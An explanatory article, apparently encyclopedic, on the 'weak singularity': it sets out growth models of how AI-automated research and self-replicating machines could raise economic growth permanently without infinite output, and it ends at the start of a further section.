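# The weak singularity: a permanent acceleration of technological progress without infinite growth

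## What a weak singularity is

A weak singularity is a lasting rise in the pace of technological progress in which output and knowledge stay finite at every date. It is called weak to distinguish it from a hard singularity, in which growth speeds up so sharply that some quantity in the mathematical model reaches infinity at a definite date. Both ideas are part of a debate about how economic growth would change if artificial intelligence did much of the work of research, including research on AI itself.

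The broader idea of a "technological singularity" is older than this debate. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes a 1958 tribute in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with John von Neumann about ever faster progress and a point beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism, arguing that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The term "technological singularity" comes from a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

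Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has misled many people, who take it to mean a curve that rises to infinity and so dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Distinguishing weak singularities from hard ones helps avoid this mistake. Someone who rejects infinite growth, as nearly everybody does, still has to decide whether growth will speed up, by how much and for how long.

### Measuring growth

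The growth rate of a quantity is the amount it gains over a period, divided by its size at the start. An economy that produces 100 units one year and 102 the next has grown by 2%. The continuous growth rate of a quantity A is (dA/dt)/A, where dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given instant. The figures below use continuous compounding, which means that each gain immediately starts producing further gains. This makes little difference at low rates, since 2% compounded continuously comes to 2.02% over a year.

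A quantity that grows at a steady rate has a steady doubling time, equal to 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate. At 2% a year it doubles in about 35 years, and at 4% in a little over 17.

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. Acceleration here means a rise in the percentage rate, so an economy that has grown by 2% a year for two centuries has not accelerated. People often think such growth is accelerating because an exponential curve gets steeper on an ordinary graph.

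Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, so that it eventually overtakes every exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses the same definition. The rate must rise past any fixed level. A quantity whose growth rate rises from 2% towards 5% but never passes 5% doesn't qualify, because one growing at a steady 6% eventually overtakes it.

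Hyperbolic growth is the simplest kind that reaches infinity at a finite date. In the most basic case, the growth rate is proportional to the quantity, so each doubling of the quantity also doubles the growth rate and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 25 years, the second takes 12.5, the third 6.25, and so on. The infinite series of these intervals adds up to 50 years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 50, and the curve has no value at year 50 or after.

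A claim about a singularity is also incomplete unless it is clear what is growing. Output is the total of final goods and services that an economy produces, valued at fixed prices so that inflation does not count as growth. Knowledge, or technology, is whatever lets people get more output from the same workers and machines. Output and knowledge can grow at different rates for a long time, and so can output and the abilities of AI systems. For example, the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but that economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years.

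### Five outcomes

Suppose that some measure of output or knowledge has been growing at a steady rate, and that advanced AI then arrives. Leaving aside a collapse, five things can happen to the path:

1. Growth goes on at its old rate.
2. There is a level gain: the quantity rises by some one-off proportion, after which growth returns to its old rate.
3. Growth steps up to a faster rate and stays there.
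4. The growth rate rises without bound, but the quantity is finite at every date. Economists call this a Type I growth explosion.
5. The quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. This is a Type II growth explosion.

A weak singularity is either a step to a faster rate or a Type I explosion. A hard singularity is a Type II explosion. Unchanged growth and a level gain are not singularities, though a level gain may be large and very welcome.

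Most of this classification comes from *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of the economics of AI by Trammell and Korinek (2020), which took the labels "Type I" and "Type II" from a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues. The survey lists a fall in growth, a permanent rise in growth, and the two kinds of explosion. It has no separate entry for a level gain, presumably because it is about long-run growth rates, which a level gain doesn't change. The classification here includes level gains because they are the outcome that a weak singularity most resembles while it is happening.

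The table shows the differences in a numerical example. Every path starts from 1 in year 0, and the underlying growth rate is 2% a year.

| Path | Formula | Year 25 | Year 40 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged growth at 2% | e^(0.02t) | 1.65 | 2.23 | 2.72 |
| Immediate level gain of 30%, then 2% | 1.3 × e^(0.02t) | 2.14 | 2.89 | 3.53 |
| Immediate step to 4% | e^(0.04t) | 2.72 | 4.95 | 7.39 |
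| Growth rate starts at 2% and doubles every 20 years (Type I) | e^(0.577 × (2^(t/20) − 1)) | 2.22 | 5.65 | 14.7 |
| Hyperbola (Type II) | 1/(1 − t/50) | 2.00 | 5.00 | infinite |

The most explosive path, the hyperbola, is the furthest behind of the four altered paths at year 25. It has reached 2.00, which is below even the level gain. By year 40 it has passed the economy that stepped up to 4%, but it still trails the Type I path, and it takes the lead only a little after year 43. A path's position at an early date is therefore a poor guide to its class. The classes differ in their eventual behavior, and paths from different classes can stay close together for decades.

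On the Type I path, growth never stops accelerating, but the quantity is finite at every date. People tend to assume that such growth must reach infinity in a finite time. The growth rate is 8% in year 40, about 11% in year 50 and 64% in year 100, when the quantity is about 59 million times its starting size. The doublings keep getting faster, but only a finite number of them fit into any finite time.

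After a 30% level gain, the extra growth ends, but the economy stays 30% above its old path for ever, and the gap measured in goods and services keeps widening. In the example, the gain equals about 13 years of ordinary progress. The step to 4% growth takes about as long to build up the same lead, so until then the economy is larger with the level gain.

In practice a gain of this size would arrive gradually. If it were spread evenly over those 13 years, growth would be 4% a year, the same as on the path with a permanent step, until the gain ran out. A growth forecast for the next decade or so therefore doesn't settle whether the change is a level gain or a permanent step. Moll and Imas regard growth of 4–5% over the next 10 to 15 years as a reasonable baseline. With underlying growth of 2%, that forecast fits both the start of a permanent step and a level gain of between 20% and 60%.

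A level gain could arise if AI sped up some tasks enormously but left others as slow as before, because the slow tasks would then limit the whole chain. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these slow tasks weak links. He gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

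The Industrial Revolution is the obvious precedent for a permanent step up in the growth rate. Philip Trammell said in an interview with the podcast The Inside View that output per person grew by something like 0.1% a year before it and about 2% afterwards, a twentyfold increase. A later version of the survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023), *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describes constant exponential growth as a recent anomaly in the longer record. Since the growth rate has risen before, its steadiness over the past two centuries is weak evidence that it cannot rise again.

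The precedent also exposes a gap in the definition. How big does a step have to be? A permanent rise from 2% to 2.1% would satisfy the wording, and nobody would call it a singularity of any kind. Trammell's own solution, for what he calls "transformative" AI, was to consider a second twentyfold rise, to 40% a year, and then to settle for something lower, perhaps 12% or 15%, on the ground that such rates already lie well outside historical experience. The step to 4% in the table falls far short of that line. Moll and Imas, for their part, think that even 4–5% would be massive. No natural threshold exists, so anyone who predicts a step should say how large it is. (A Type I explosion escapes the problem, since a rate that rises without bound crosses every line sooner or later.)

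### The idea production function

The paths in the table are only shapes. To say which of them AI would bring about, one needs an account of where new knowledge comes from, and most economists who work on the question begin with the same equation:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

This is the idea production function. A is the stock of existing knowledge, and dA/dt is the amount of new knowledge produced per unit of time. L is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how productive they are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits the equation to work the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and writes the second exponent as 1 − β, which is equivalent.

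The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research output increases when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the output of new knowledge if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The usual reason for a value below 1 is that people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate one another's results and spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

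The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the search for new knowledge. Earlier discoveries supply tools and concepts for later ones, which raises φ, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, which lowers it. In the podcast episode *Basil Halperin*, the economist Basil Halperin explained the second effect to Benzell and Fradkin by comparing research to picking fruit. Each fruit gives you the strength to reach a little higher, but the remaining fruit hangs higher still.

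At φ = 1, a given research effort yields the same percentage gain whatever the size of the stock of knowledge. Below 1, proportional gains get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and above 1 they get easier. Old knowledge can still help researchers when φ is below 1. If φ = 0.5 and the stock doubles, the same researchers produce 41% more new knowledge each year. But because the stock is now twice as large, its growth rate is 29% lower.

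Most estimates put φ below 1 for the economy as a whole. In Halperin's summary of the evidence, the number of researchers has grown by about 4% a year over roughly the past hundred years, while productivity growth has stayed at 1.5–2%. If proportional gains had not been getting harder, the growing number of researchers should have kept raising productivity growth.

AI enters the equation through L, because software that can do research adds to research effort. If part of that research improves the software, effort grows with knowledge. This loop can lead to a level gain, a weak singularity or a hard one, depending on λ, φ and how much of the work people still have to do.

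### What "permanent" means

Nothing physical can grow exponentially for ever. Sandberg points out that even if a civilisation spreads through space at the speed of light, the volume it can reach grows only with the cube of time. The annual growth rate of that volume is 3 divided by the number of years elapsed, which is 2% after 150 years and 1% after 300. Growth in any output that depends on matter and energy must eventually slow to match.

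It is less clear that knowledge has such a limit. Physics caps the information that a region can hold, but the cap is very high. Sandberg puts it at around 10^43 bits for an object with a mass of one kilogram and a size of one metre. He also considers the possibility that the number of useful facts about nature is finite, in which case knowledge would follow an S-shaped curve and level off.

Permanent 4% growth is impossible for the same reason that infinite output is. The impossibility of infinite output is a popular argument for expecting gentler growth than a hard singularity, but it also rules out growing at 4% forever. Trammell and Korinek make this point about every form of eternal exponential growth, and in The Inside View Trammell added that even constant output is impossible past the end of the universe. Real growth can follow one of these curves for a while, until some factor outside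 the model takes over.

In the later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek argue that hard resource limits are unlikely to constrain growth in the foreseeable future. The share of income that goes to natural resources is below 5% and is not noticeably rising, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use can grow 5,000-fold and, as a crude assumption, rises in proportion to output, growth at 2% a year could continue for about 425 years before reaching that limit. A step up to 4% would shorten this to a little over 210 years. The Type I path from the table would reach the limit in about 80 years, and the hyperbola would reach it four days before the 50-year mark.

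These numbers are only an illustration, since other constraints would probably bind earlier. Chip factories take years to build, and experiments take time to run. Still, the numbers show that a hyperbola can describe almost all of the history even if infinite growth is impossible, because cutting it off at a factor of 5,000 removes less than a week. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the more general point that a hyperbolic model may fit for only a short time but over a very large range of capabilities, which would count as success by the ordinary standards of modelling.

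Sandberg reports that published models of knowledge often use equations chosen to exclude explosive growth. He cites economists who follow Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, in rejecting models where knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg seems right to reply that a highly abstract model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. If that test were applied fairly, exponential models would fail it too.

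A drawback of classifying paths by what happens as time or knowledge goes to infinity is that we will only ever observe a finite stretch of the curve. There is also little reason to expect the exponents to stay constant. When Benzell asked whether today's parameters would still hold once hyperbolic growth began, Halperin agreed that he had no reason to think them stable across ten orders of magnitude. He prefers to treat such models as fables in mathematical form, which are good for insight but bad for quantitative forecasts.

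An acceleration counts as permanent here if nothing in the process itself returns growth to its old rate, and if outside limits are far enough away to allow decades or centuries of faster progress. A rise in growth to 4% would therefore count even if an energy shortage ended it two centuries later. A level gain does not count, because it stops once AI has sped up all the tasks it can.

### How writers use the words

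The word "singularity" alone is nearly useless as a technical term, because Sandberg found nine meanings in circulation. Five concern growth: accelerating change; technology that helps to improve technology; an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems make themselves smarter still; a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection ends in a crisis; and an inflexion point, where growth on an S-shaped curve turns from speeding up to slowing down. Three more describe events that need not involve any particular growth path: the arrival of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and a transition to some new form of organisation, as when posthuman or artificial minds succeed humanity. The ninth is infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible.

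Of Sandberg's nine definitions, only the ninth describes a hard singularity, and none of the others quite describes a weak one. "Accelerating change" comes closest, but Sandberg includes exponential growth in it as well as faster kinds, so an economy that grew at a constant 2% a year forever would qualify.

Economists often use "singularity" loosely. Nordhaus (2015) gave the name "Singularity" to the hypothesis that growth will accelerate sharply once computing and AI cross some boundary. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, used it for a break with past growth more dramatic than those that farming and industry brought about. For the economics writer Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, it is a period of growth so rapid that the intuitions of standard economics begin to fail. All three definitions would cover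 both weak and hard singularities. Trammell and Korinek noticed this ambiguity and mostly avoid the word, noting that only a Type II explosion is a singularity in the literal mathematical sense. The host of The Inside View still talked to Trammell about a "singularity of type I", in which nothing becomes infinite.

The term causes even more confusion outside economics. In 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". DT Next's *AI hype* compared the remark with Vinge's idea of machines that exceed human intelligence and improve themselves beyond human prediction or control. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered several other definitions, including the merging of people with computers, and rejected the claim under every definition he considered. He also objected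 that the executives who announce a singularity never say what they mean by one. Altman gave no growth rate, which his remark would need if it were a claim about growth. According to the educational site AISafety.info, people who work on AI alignment have largely abandoned the term.

The phrase "weak singularity" appears in the literature with a different meaning. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. His strong singularity is the hard singularity defined above, while his weak one is the crossing of a threshold and implies nothing about growth. He notes that machines could overtake people after a period of linear or slower progress. In his scheme a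 strong singularity guarantees a weak one, because a quantity that goes to infinity passes the human level on the way. In the sense used here the two exclude each other, because a weak singularity requires every quantity to stay finite.

Kendiukhov's paper also includes a weak singularity as defined here, though it does not name it. In one variant of his model, the growth rate of machine intelligence depends only on the logarithm of the intelligence doing the engineering. Progress then accelerates forever without reaching infinity, which makes it a Type I explosion.

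"Weak singularity" is an informal label for a lasting acceleration of technological progress that stays finite. Growth theory has no standard definition of it, and it is not known who first used the phrase in this sense. Economists who want to be exact name the growth path instead.

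## How growth could settle at a permanently faster rate

In the milder kind of weak singularity, growth steps up to a faster constant rate. This requires some input to progress to switch permanently to a faster growth rate, because the effect of a one-off boost wears off. Two inputs could plausibly do this: the computing power that runs AI researchers, and the stock of machines in an economy that no longer needs workers to operate them.

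### Why extra researchers give only a level gain

Any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example that a million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Each person's income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which in turn depends on how many people are looking for new ones. Economists disagree about whether having more researchers permanently raises the growth rate.

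In the model that Paul Romer published in 1990, adding researchers permanently raises the growth rate. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, gives a simplified version in which the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of researchers. This is the idea production function with both exponents equal to 1. With ten times as many researchers, knowledge permanently grows ten times as fast. If Romer's equation were right, AI could permanently raise the growth rate by adding a fixed number of artificial researchers and keeping them at work.

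But under that equation, the expanding research workforce of the past century should have kept raising the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, rejected this prediction as inconsistent with the record of the industrialised countries. For example, Jones reports in his 2021 paper that the density of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year for decades after 1971, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Under Romer's equation, the growth rate should also have risen 18-fold, to more than 600% a year.

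Jones's alternative is to let φ be less than 1, so that proportional gains get harder to find. The long-run growth rate then follows in a few lines. Start from the idea production function and divide both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of knowledge, g:

g = δ L^λ A^(φ − 1)

Suppose that research effort L grows at a steady rate n. The term L^λ then grows at the rate λn, and this pushes g up. Since φ − 1 is negative, the growing stock of knowledge pushes g down, at the rate (1 − φ)g. Growth holds steady only when the two forces cancel, so that λn = (1 − φ)g, or

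g = λn/(1 − φ)

Growth returns to this rate, g, whether it starts above or below it. If knowledge grows faster than g, the difficulty of finding new gains rises faster than research effort, and growth slows down. If knowledge grows more slowly than g, research effort rises faster than the difficulty, and growth speeds up. In the simplest version of the model, output per person rises in proportion to A, so it also grows at rate g.

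If λ = 1, φ = −1 and n = 4%, the formula gives g = 4%/2 = 2%, which is close to the growth rate of the past century. A φ of −1 means that when the stock of knowledge doubles, the same researchers find half as much new knowledge per year. This value is only an illustration, and Jones reads the US data as nearer to −2.

If the number of researchers rose tenfold overnight and then kept growing at 4% a year, growth would jump from 2% to 20%. It would fall to about 5% after ten years and 3% after 25, and after a century it would be almost back at 2%. The stock of knowledge would end up larger than it would otherwise have been by a factor of 10^(1/2), or about 3.2. Even a tenfold expansion of research would therefore increase the stock of knowledge without changing its long-run growth rate. Jones makes a similar calculation for the growth in the world's researchers as China and India develop. With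 his parameters, a threefold increase in researchers would eventually raise incomes by 44%, and a sevenfold increase would raise them by 91%.

A one-time improvement in researchers' abilities doesn't change this. If schooling doubles what a researcher can do, and every later generation gets the same schooling, research effort doubles only once. The same is true of replacing every human scientist with an AI system that is ten times as good but never improves.

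In the example, lasting growth of 10% a year needs research effort to grow by 20% a year, and humans can't supply that for long. According to Jones's paper, the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among its more than 7 billion people. If their number grew by 20% a year, everyone alive would have to be a researcher in a little over 30 years. Growth in US research employment has instead slowed, from 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1% a year afterwards. If the number of researchers eventually shrinks along with the population, the model implies that knowledge approaches a fixed ceiling. An economy without AI might therefore not keep growing at 2% either, so the baseline for measuring any step up in growth could be falling.

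### When AI does the research

The limit on the number of human researchers doesn't apply to software, because people can run as many copies as they have computers for. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months for six years.

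Better software also lets the same chips do more research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares such efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. The usual way to put this into the model, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* follows, is to set research effort equal to compute times software efficiency: L = C × A. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

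dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ + φ)

The derivation then goes through as before. Let g_C be the growth rate of compute. Growth holds steady when the push from compute, λg_C, equals the drag from harder discoveries, which is now (1 − φ − λ)g, so that

g = λ g_C/(1 − φ − λ)

The extra λ in the denominator comes from the feedback loop, in which better software does more research and so offsets part of the growing difficulty of research. The formula applies only below the feedback threshold, where λ + φ is less than 1.

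With λ = 1 and φ = −1, the denominator is 1, so g = g_C. If compute grows by 10% a year, knowledge also grows by 10% a year, five times the old pace. Research effort then grows by 20% a year, with 10 percentage points from additional compute and 10 from better software. This is the rate needed to sustain 10% growth in knowledge. The process does not weaken over time, so the step up in growth is permanent.

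Its size depends heavily on φ. The table keeps λ at 1 and compares human research effort that grows at 4% a year with AI research run on compute that grows at 10% a year.

| φ | Long-run growth, human researchers | Long-run growth, AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.3% | 5% |
| −1 | 2% | 10% |
| −0.5 | 2.7% | 20% |
| −0.1 | 3.6% | 100% |
| 0 (the threshold) | 4% | no constant rate |

As φ rises from −2 to −0.1, the growth rate less than triples with human researchers but increases twentyfold with AI researchers. At the threshold the formula divides by zero, so if compute keeps growing, the growth rate keeps rising instead of settling. Forecasting the size of the step therefore requires knowing φ quite precisely, and the forecast is most sensitive to φ near the threshold, where the step would be largest.

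The faster rate lasts only as long as compute keeps growing. Suppose compute stops growing when knowledge is growing by 10% a year. With λ + φ = 0 in the equation, researchers then add the same absolute amount of knowledge every year. That amount is a shrinking proportion of the growing stock, so growth falls to 5% after ten years and 2% after forty.

The model also uses A for both AI software and technology in general, which is a strong simplification. Better AI software might do little for the productivity of farms or hospitals, so A could rise quickly as a measure of AI software while output per person barely rose. Treating gains in efficiency as equivalent to having more researchers is another problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that, on the standard assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than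 Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. The paper calls this implausible, which seems right. If some discoveries need a better mind rather than more copies of a mediocre one, gains in efficiency will contribute less than the formula implies.

A stock of chips that doubles every ten months grows by about 130% a year, but much of that growth comes from rising spending, which can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. Information processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US GDP, so there is room for a long boom. After that, compute can grow only as fast as the economy that pays for it, and if people still have to make the chips, sustained growth requires a growing population. Trammell and Korinek analyze this case using an estimate under which long-run growth now equals one third of population growth. They find that automating research permanently raises that share to one half. With population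 growing at 1% a year, this is a small increase, from 0.33% to 0.5%, and it follows a period of much faster growth as more computing power goes into research.

Partial automation has a proportionately smaller effect. In a related model with λ = 1, Jones lets machines take over a share α of research tasks, and long-run growth becomes n/(1 − φ − α), where n is now population growth. At φ = −1, automating half the tasks raises the growth rate by a third, and automating all of them doubles it. Jones notes that lasers, computers and the internet have been automating research for a century without any visible rise in US growth, which is awkward for this model. He allows that growth might have slowed without them. This is a reasonable defence, given how much else in his account was pushing growth down, but the history isn't evidence for the model.

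### Steps that do not need ever more compute

Some models allow growth to settle at a permanently faster rate without research effort increasing for ever. One possibility is that research has a maximum speed, however many researchers there are, because each experiment has to wait for the one before it. Trammell gave the research group Epoch AI the example of engineers brought in to speed up an assembly line. More engineers make faster progress, but even an infinite number of them could achieve only a limited amount in five minutes.

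If a given research effort always yields the same percentage gain (φ = 1), and the growth rate cannot exceed some ceiling, then AI would raise growth to the ceiling and leave it there. The increase would be large if growth today is far below the ceiling and negligible if it is already close. As Trammell and Korinek explain, the historical data fit both this account and Jones's, because steady growth despite a growing research workforce might mean either that ideas are getting harder to find or that extra researchers add almost nothing. Trammell also suspects that the ceiling would move, since large AI systems could share information far more quickly than separate human brains can.

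Another group of models, which Jones reviewed in 1998, divides research among product lines. Growth depends on the research effort per product, and the number of products rises in proportion to the population. This explains why a larger population has not meant faster growth, but moving a larger share of people into research still raises growth permanently. By the same logic, AI that multiplied research effort without multiplying the number of products would produce a step up in the growth rate. But Jones showed that this result requires the number of products to rise in exact proportion to population and φ to equal exactly 1. With slightly different exponents, growth either explodes or ends up depending on population growth again. There is little evidence for either assumption, so these models are a weaker basis for expecting a step than the compute-driven formula.

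### Growth from machines alone

Growth could also step up without faster research if machines replaced labour in production. At present, building more factories soon becomes unprofitable because there are too few workers to staff them. Each extra machine adds less output than the last, and investment ends up mostly replacing worn-out equipment. Lasting growth in output per person therefore has to come from technology that makes workers more productive.

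Machines that can do all the work remove this limit. A factory and its robots can build a second factory with its own robots, and the second is as productive as the first. The growth rate of the economy is then

growth = savings rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose people invest 30% of output, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually. Investment adds 30% × 0.5 = 15% to the capital stock each year and wear removes 5%, so capital and output both grow by 10% a year. Trammell and Korinek describe this kind of growth as machines replicating themselves. It continues at a constant rate even without new ideas.

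The growth rate depends heavily on saving. If people invested only 10% of output, the new machines would just replace the old ones and growth would be zero. If they invested everything, growth would be 45%, the maximum possible with these machines without better technology.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated the maximum growth rate from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He found that if robots did the work, physical output could double about once a year using 2017 methods. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, doubling would take 20 months, or growth of about 52% a year. These rates are higher than 10% partly because his fastest-growing economy makes mainly machinery, materials and energy.

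Binder's calculation measures physical output, and he doesn't convert it to GDP because prices would change drastically. He also doesn't think the economy could reach these rates immediately. Robots and the tools for making them are scarce, so at first overall production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four.

The argument depends on how complete the automation is. Binder estimates that an economy where people still have to do one task in 20 could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects AI to have taken over the remaining tasks by then. If it had not, the 20-fold expansion would be a one-time increase in output rather than a permanent increase in the growth rate.

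It is also hard to stop growth from speeding up further. Once machines make the chips, the economy can build more compute whenever it grows, so the growth rate of compute is no longer an independent input to the formula. In the example where g = g_C, if compute grows exactly as fast as knowledge, the equation holds at any growth rate, and there is no particular rate for the economy to settle at. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, alongside the technological one. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, so a constant faster rate requires their combined effect to be fairly weak.

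### Earlier steps in the growth rate

The best evidence that a growth rate can step up and stay up is that it seems to have done so before. Robin Hanson divides economic history into a sequence of exponential growth modes, each with its own doubling time. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* summarises his estimates. The arrival of farming multiplied the growth rate of total output by about 250, and the arrival of industry multiplied it by about 60. The world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. Working backwards, output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and every 225,000 years before it. (The rise in growth per person was smaller, because the population also began to grow faster.)

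Hanson suggested that another jump of the same size might follow. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives a new doubling time of three weeks to three months, although the passage quoted in the essay gives a week to a month. If the change took as many doublings as the Industrial Revolution did, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear sign.

The Foresight essay objects that an endless series of such jumps would itself be a hard singularity. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and the doublings keep getting much shorter, infinitely many modes fit into a finite time. The essay favors jumps that shrink by a factor of four each time, from 250 to 60 to 15, which would bring the doubling time down to one year. It reasonably calls part of this argument "a shot in the dark", since we can't infer from two past jumps whether there will be a third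 or how large it would be.

The Industrial Revolution is by far the better documented of the two, and it was slow. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) gives rough figures for growth in consumption per person: about zero in 1750, 0.8% a year in 1825, 1.3% in 1905 and 2% in 1995. Growth steadied earlier in the United States, the leading economy. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports that income per person there grew by 1.75% a year between 1870 and 1929 and by 1.95% between 1950 and 1994. Growth had accelerated and then held nearly constant for over a century, as it should after a step up in the growth rate.

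Even this case is in serious doubt. In his 2021 paper, Jones attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth, the one source that can continue indefinitely in his model. The rest came from more education, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research. None of these can rise forever, so about 1.6 of the 2 percentage points of growth may be temporary. If Jones is right, the most famous example of a permanent step up in growth is largely a level gain spread over generations, and people living through it had good reason to think it was permanent.

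Hanson's 1998 paper also offers a reason why growth might have two speeds. People prefer to have things sooner, so they invest only if the return compensates them for waiting. In the slow mode, this impatience largely fixes the rate of return, so better technology leads people to invest a larger share of their resources but has little effect on what they earn from it. In the fast mode, people already invest nearly as much as they ever will, so further improvements in technology raise returns and speed up growth.

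With Hanson's figures for 1995, and the standard assumption about people's aversion to risk, the return on investment works out as

(3% impatience − 1.4% population growth)/(50% − 34%) = 10%

The 50% is the share of an investment's benefits that the investor keeps, which Hanson admits is a somewhat arbitrary guess. The 34% is the share of capital used to make more capital. Total growth is 34% of the 10% return, or 3.4% a year. If the invested share rose to 45%, the return would be 32% and total growth more than 14%. As the share approached 50%, growth would rise steeply. Hanson extended the historical rise in investment and expected the world to reach the fast mode around 2150.

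Hanson doubted that any single invention could bring about the fast growth mode much sooner. To do so, an invention would have to raise the return on the worst project that anyone still funds, which means improving almost every kind of capital. Free electricity wouldn't be enough, since most of what consumers pay for is delivery. AI that could do any human job is a much better candidate than anything available in 1998, because nearly every project uses labour. But some of the bottlenecks on Hanson's list, including land, waste disposal and regulatory approval, would remain. His model doesn't determine whether growth in the fast mode would be constant or keep rising.

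### Whether resources would stop it

Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that people who forecast very fast growth underrate how hard it is to sustain even ordinary growth. He cites the historian Ian Morris, who observed that if the world economy grew for another century at its historical average of 3.5%, it would be about 30 times larger, and the resources we now use could not support it. Hammond says that if 3% growth already requires transforming the materials we use, much higher rates should be hard to believe.

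The strongest form of the argument is about time. At 10% a year, the economy becomes 30 times larger in 34 years, so engineers would have 34 years rather than a century to find substitutes. China's long run of growth at around 10% a year is only a partial precedent because, as Hammond notes, China started from a much lower base.

The argument is weaker as a limit on how large the economy can get. Morris's point applies to making more of the same goods in the same way, but growth has always changed both the goods and how they are made. Even if energy use rose in proportion to output, the economy could grow 10% a year for about 85 years before its energy use matched the sunlight reaching the ground. Rare-earth metals are widespread at low concentrations, as Trammell and Korinek note, so people could keep extracting them with enough energy.

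Binder adds that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would do little to slow growth. He makes an exception for oil, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Switching from fossil fuels to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen his doubling time to nearly two years. Heat might become a problem sooner than fuel. After 50-fold growth, which takes 39 years at 10%, energy use would equal about 1% of the sunlight reaching the surface. Power from nuclear plants would add to the Earth's heat, while solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway. Resources therefore seem sufficient for several decades of 10% growth, but not for many centuries.

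Hammond has a more technical objection to growth from machines alone. The calculation assumes that doubling the machines exactly doubles output. If output rises by even slightly less, growth from accumulation eventually dies away, and if it rises by more, growth in the model accelerates without limit. He thinks a forecast that depends on such a precise value is fragile.

Trammell and Korinek's treatment of land suggests how growth could settle at a faster rate. Suppose that land and other natural resources keep a fixed 5% share of income and cannot expand, while machines earn the other 95%. Doubling the machines then slightly less than doubles output. Machines alone can't sustain growth, but they greatly amplify improvements in technology, because each improvement raises output, and investing some of that output in more machines raises it further. The long-run growth rate equals the rate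 of technological improvement divided by one minus the machines' share of income. If technology improves by 1% a year, a machine share of one third gives growth of 1.5%, and a share of 95% gives 20%. This faster rate stays constant as long as technology keeps improving at a constant rate, so scarce land is one of the few things that could hold growth at a new steady pace.

Hammond himself expects something close to a step, with AI bringing a dramatic but temporary speed-up and then a higher balanced growth rate, though he doubts that annual growth of 30% could ever last. But he also argues that technology improves by a constant absolute amount each year, and that a new general-purpose technology, such as electricity or AI, makes that amount larger. Adding the same amount each year to a growing total makes the percentage growth rate fall towards zero, as it did in the earlier example when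 compute stopped growing. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast of a higher balanced growth rate, and only that forecast describes a weak singularity.

The weak point in the land calculation is its assumption that technology improves at a constant 1% a year. If machines also do the research, every increase in output supplies more researchers, and technology could improve faster. Trammell and Korinek find that a resource share below 5% would then be too small to prevent growth from accelerating, at least until resources became much scarcer than they are today.

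## How growth could keep speeding up and still stay finite

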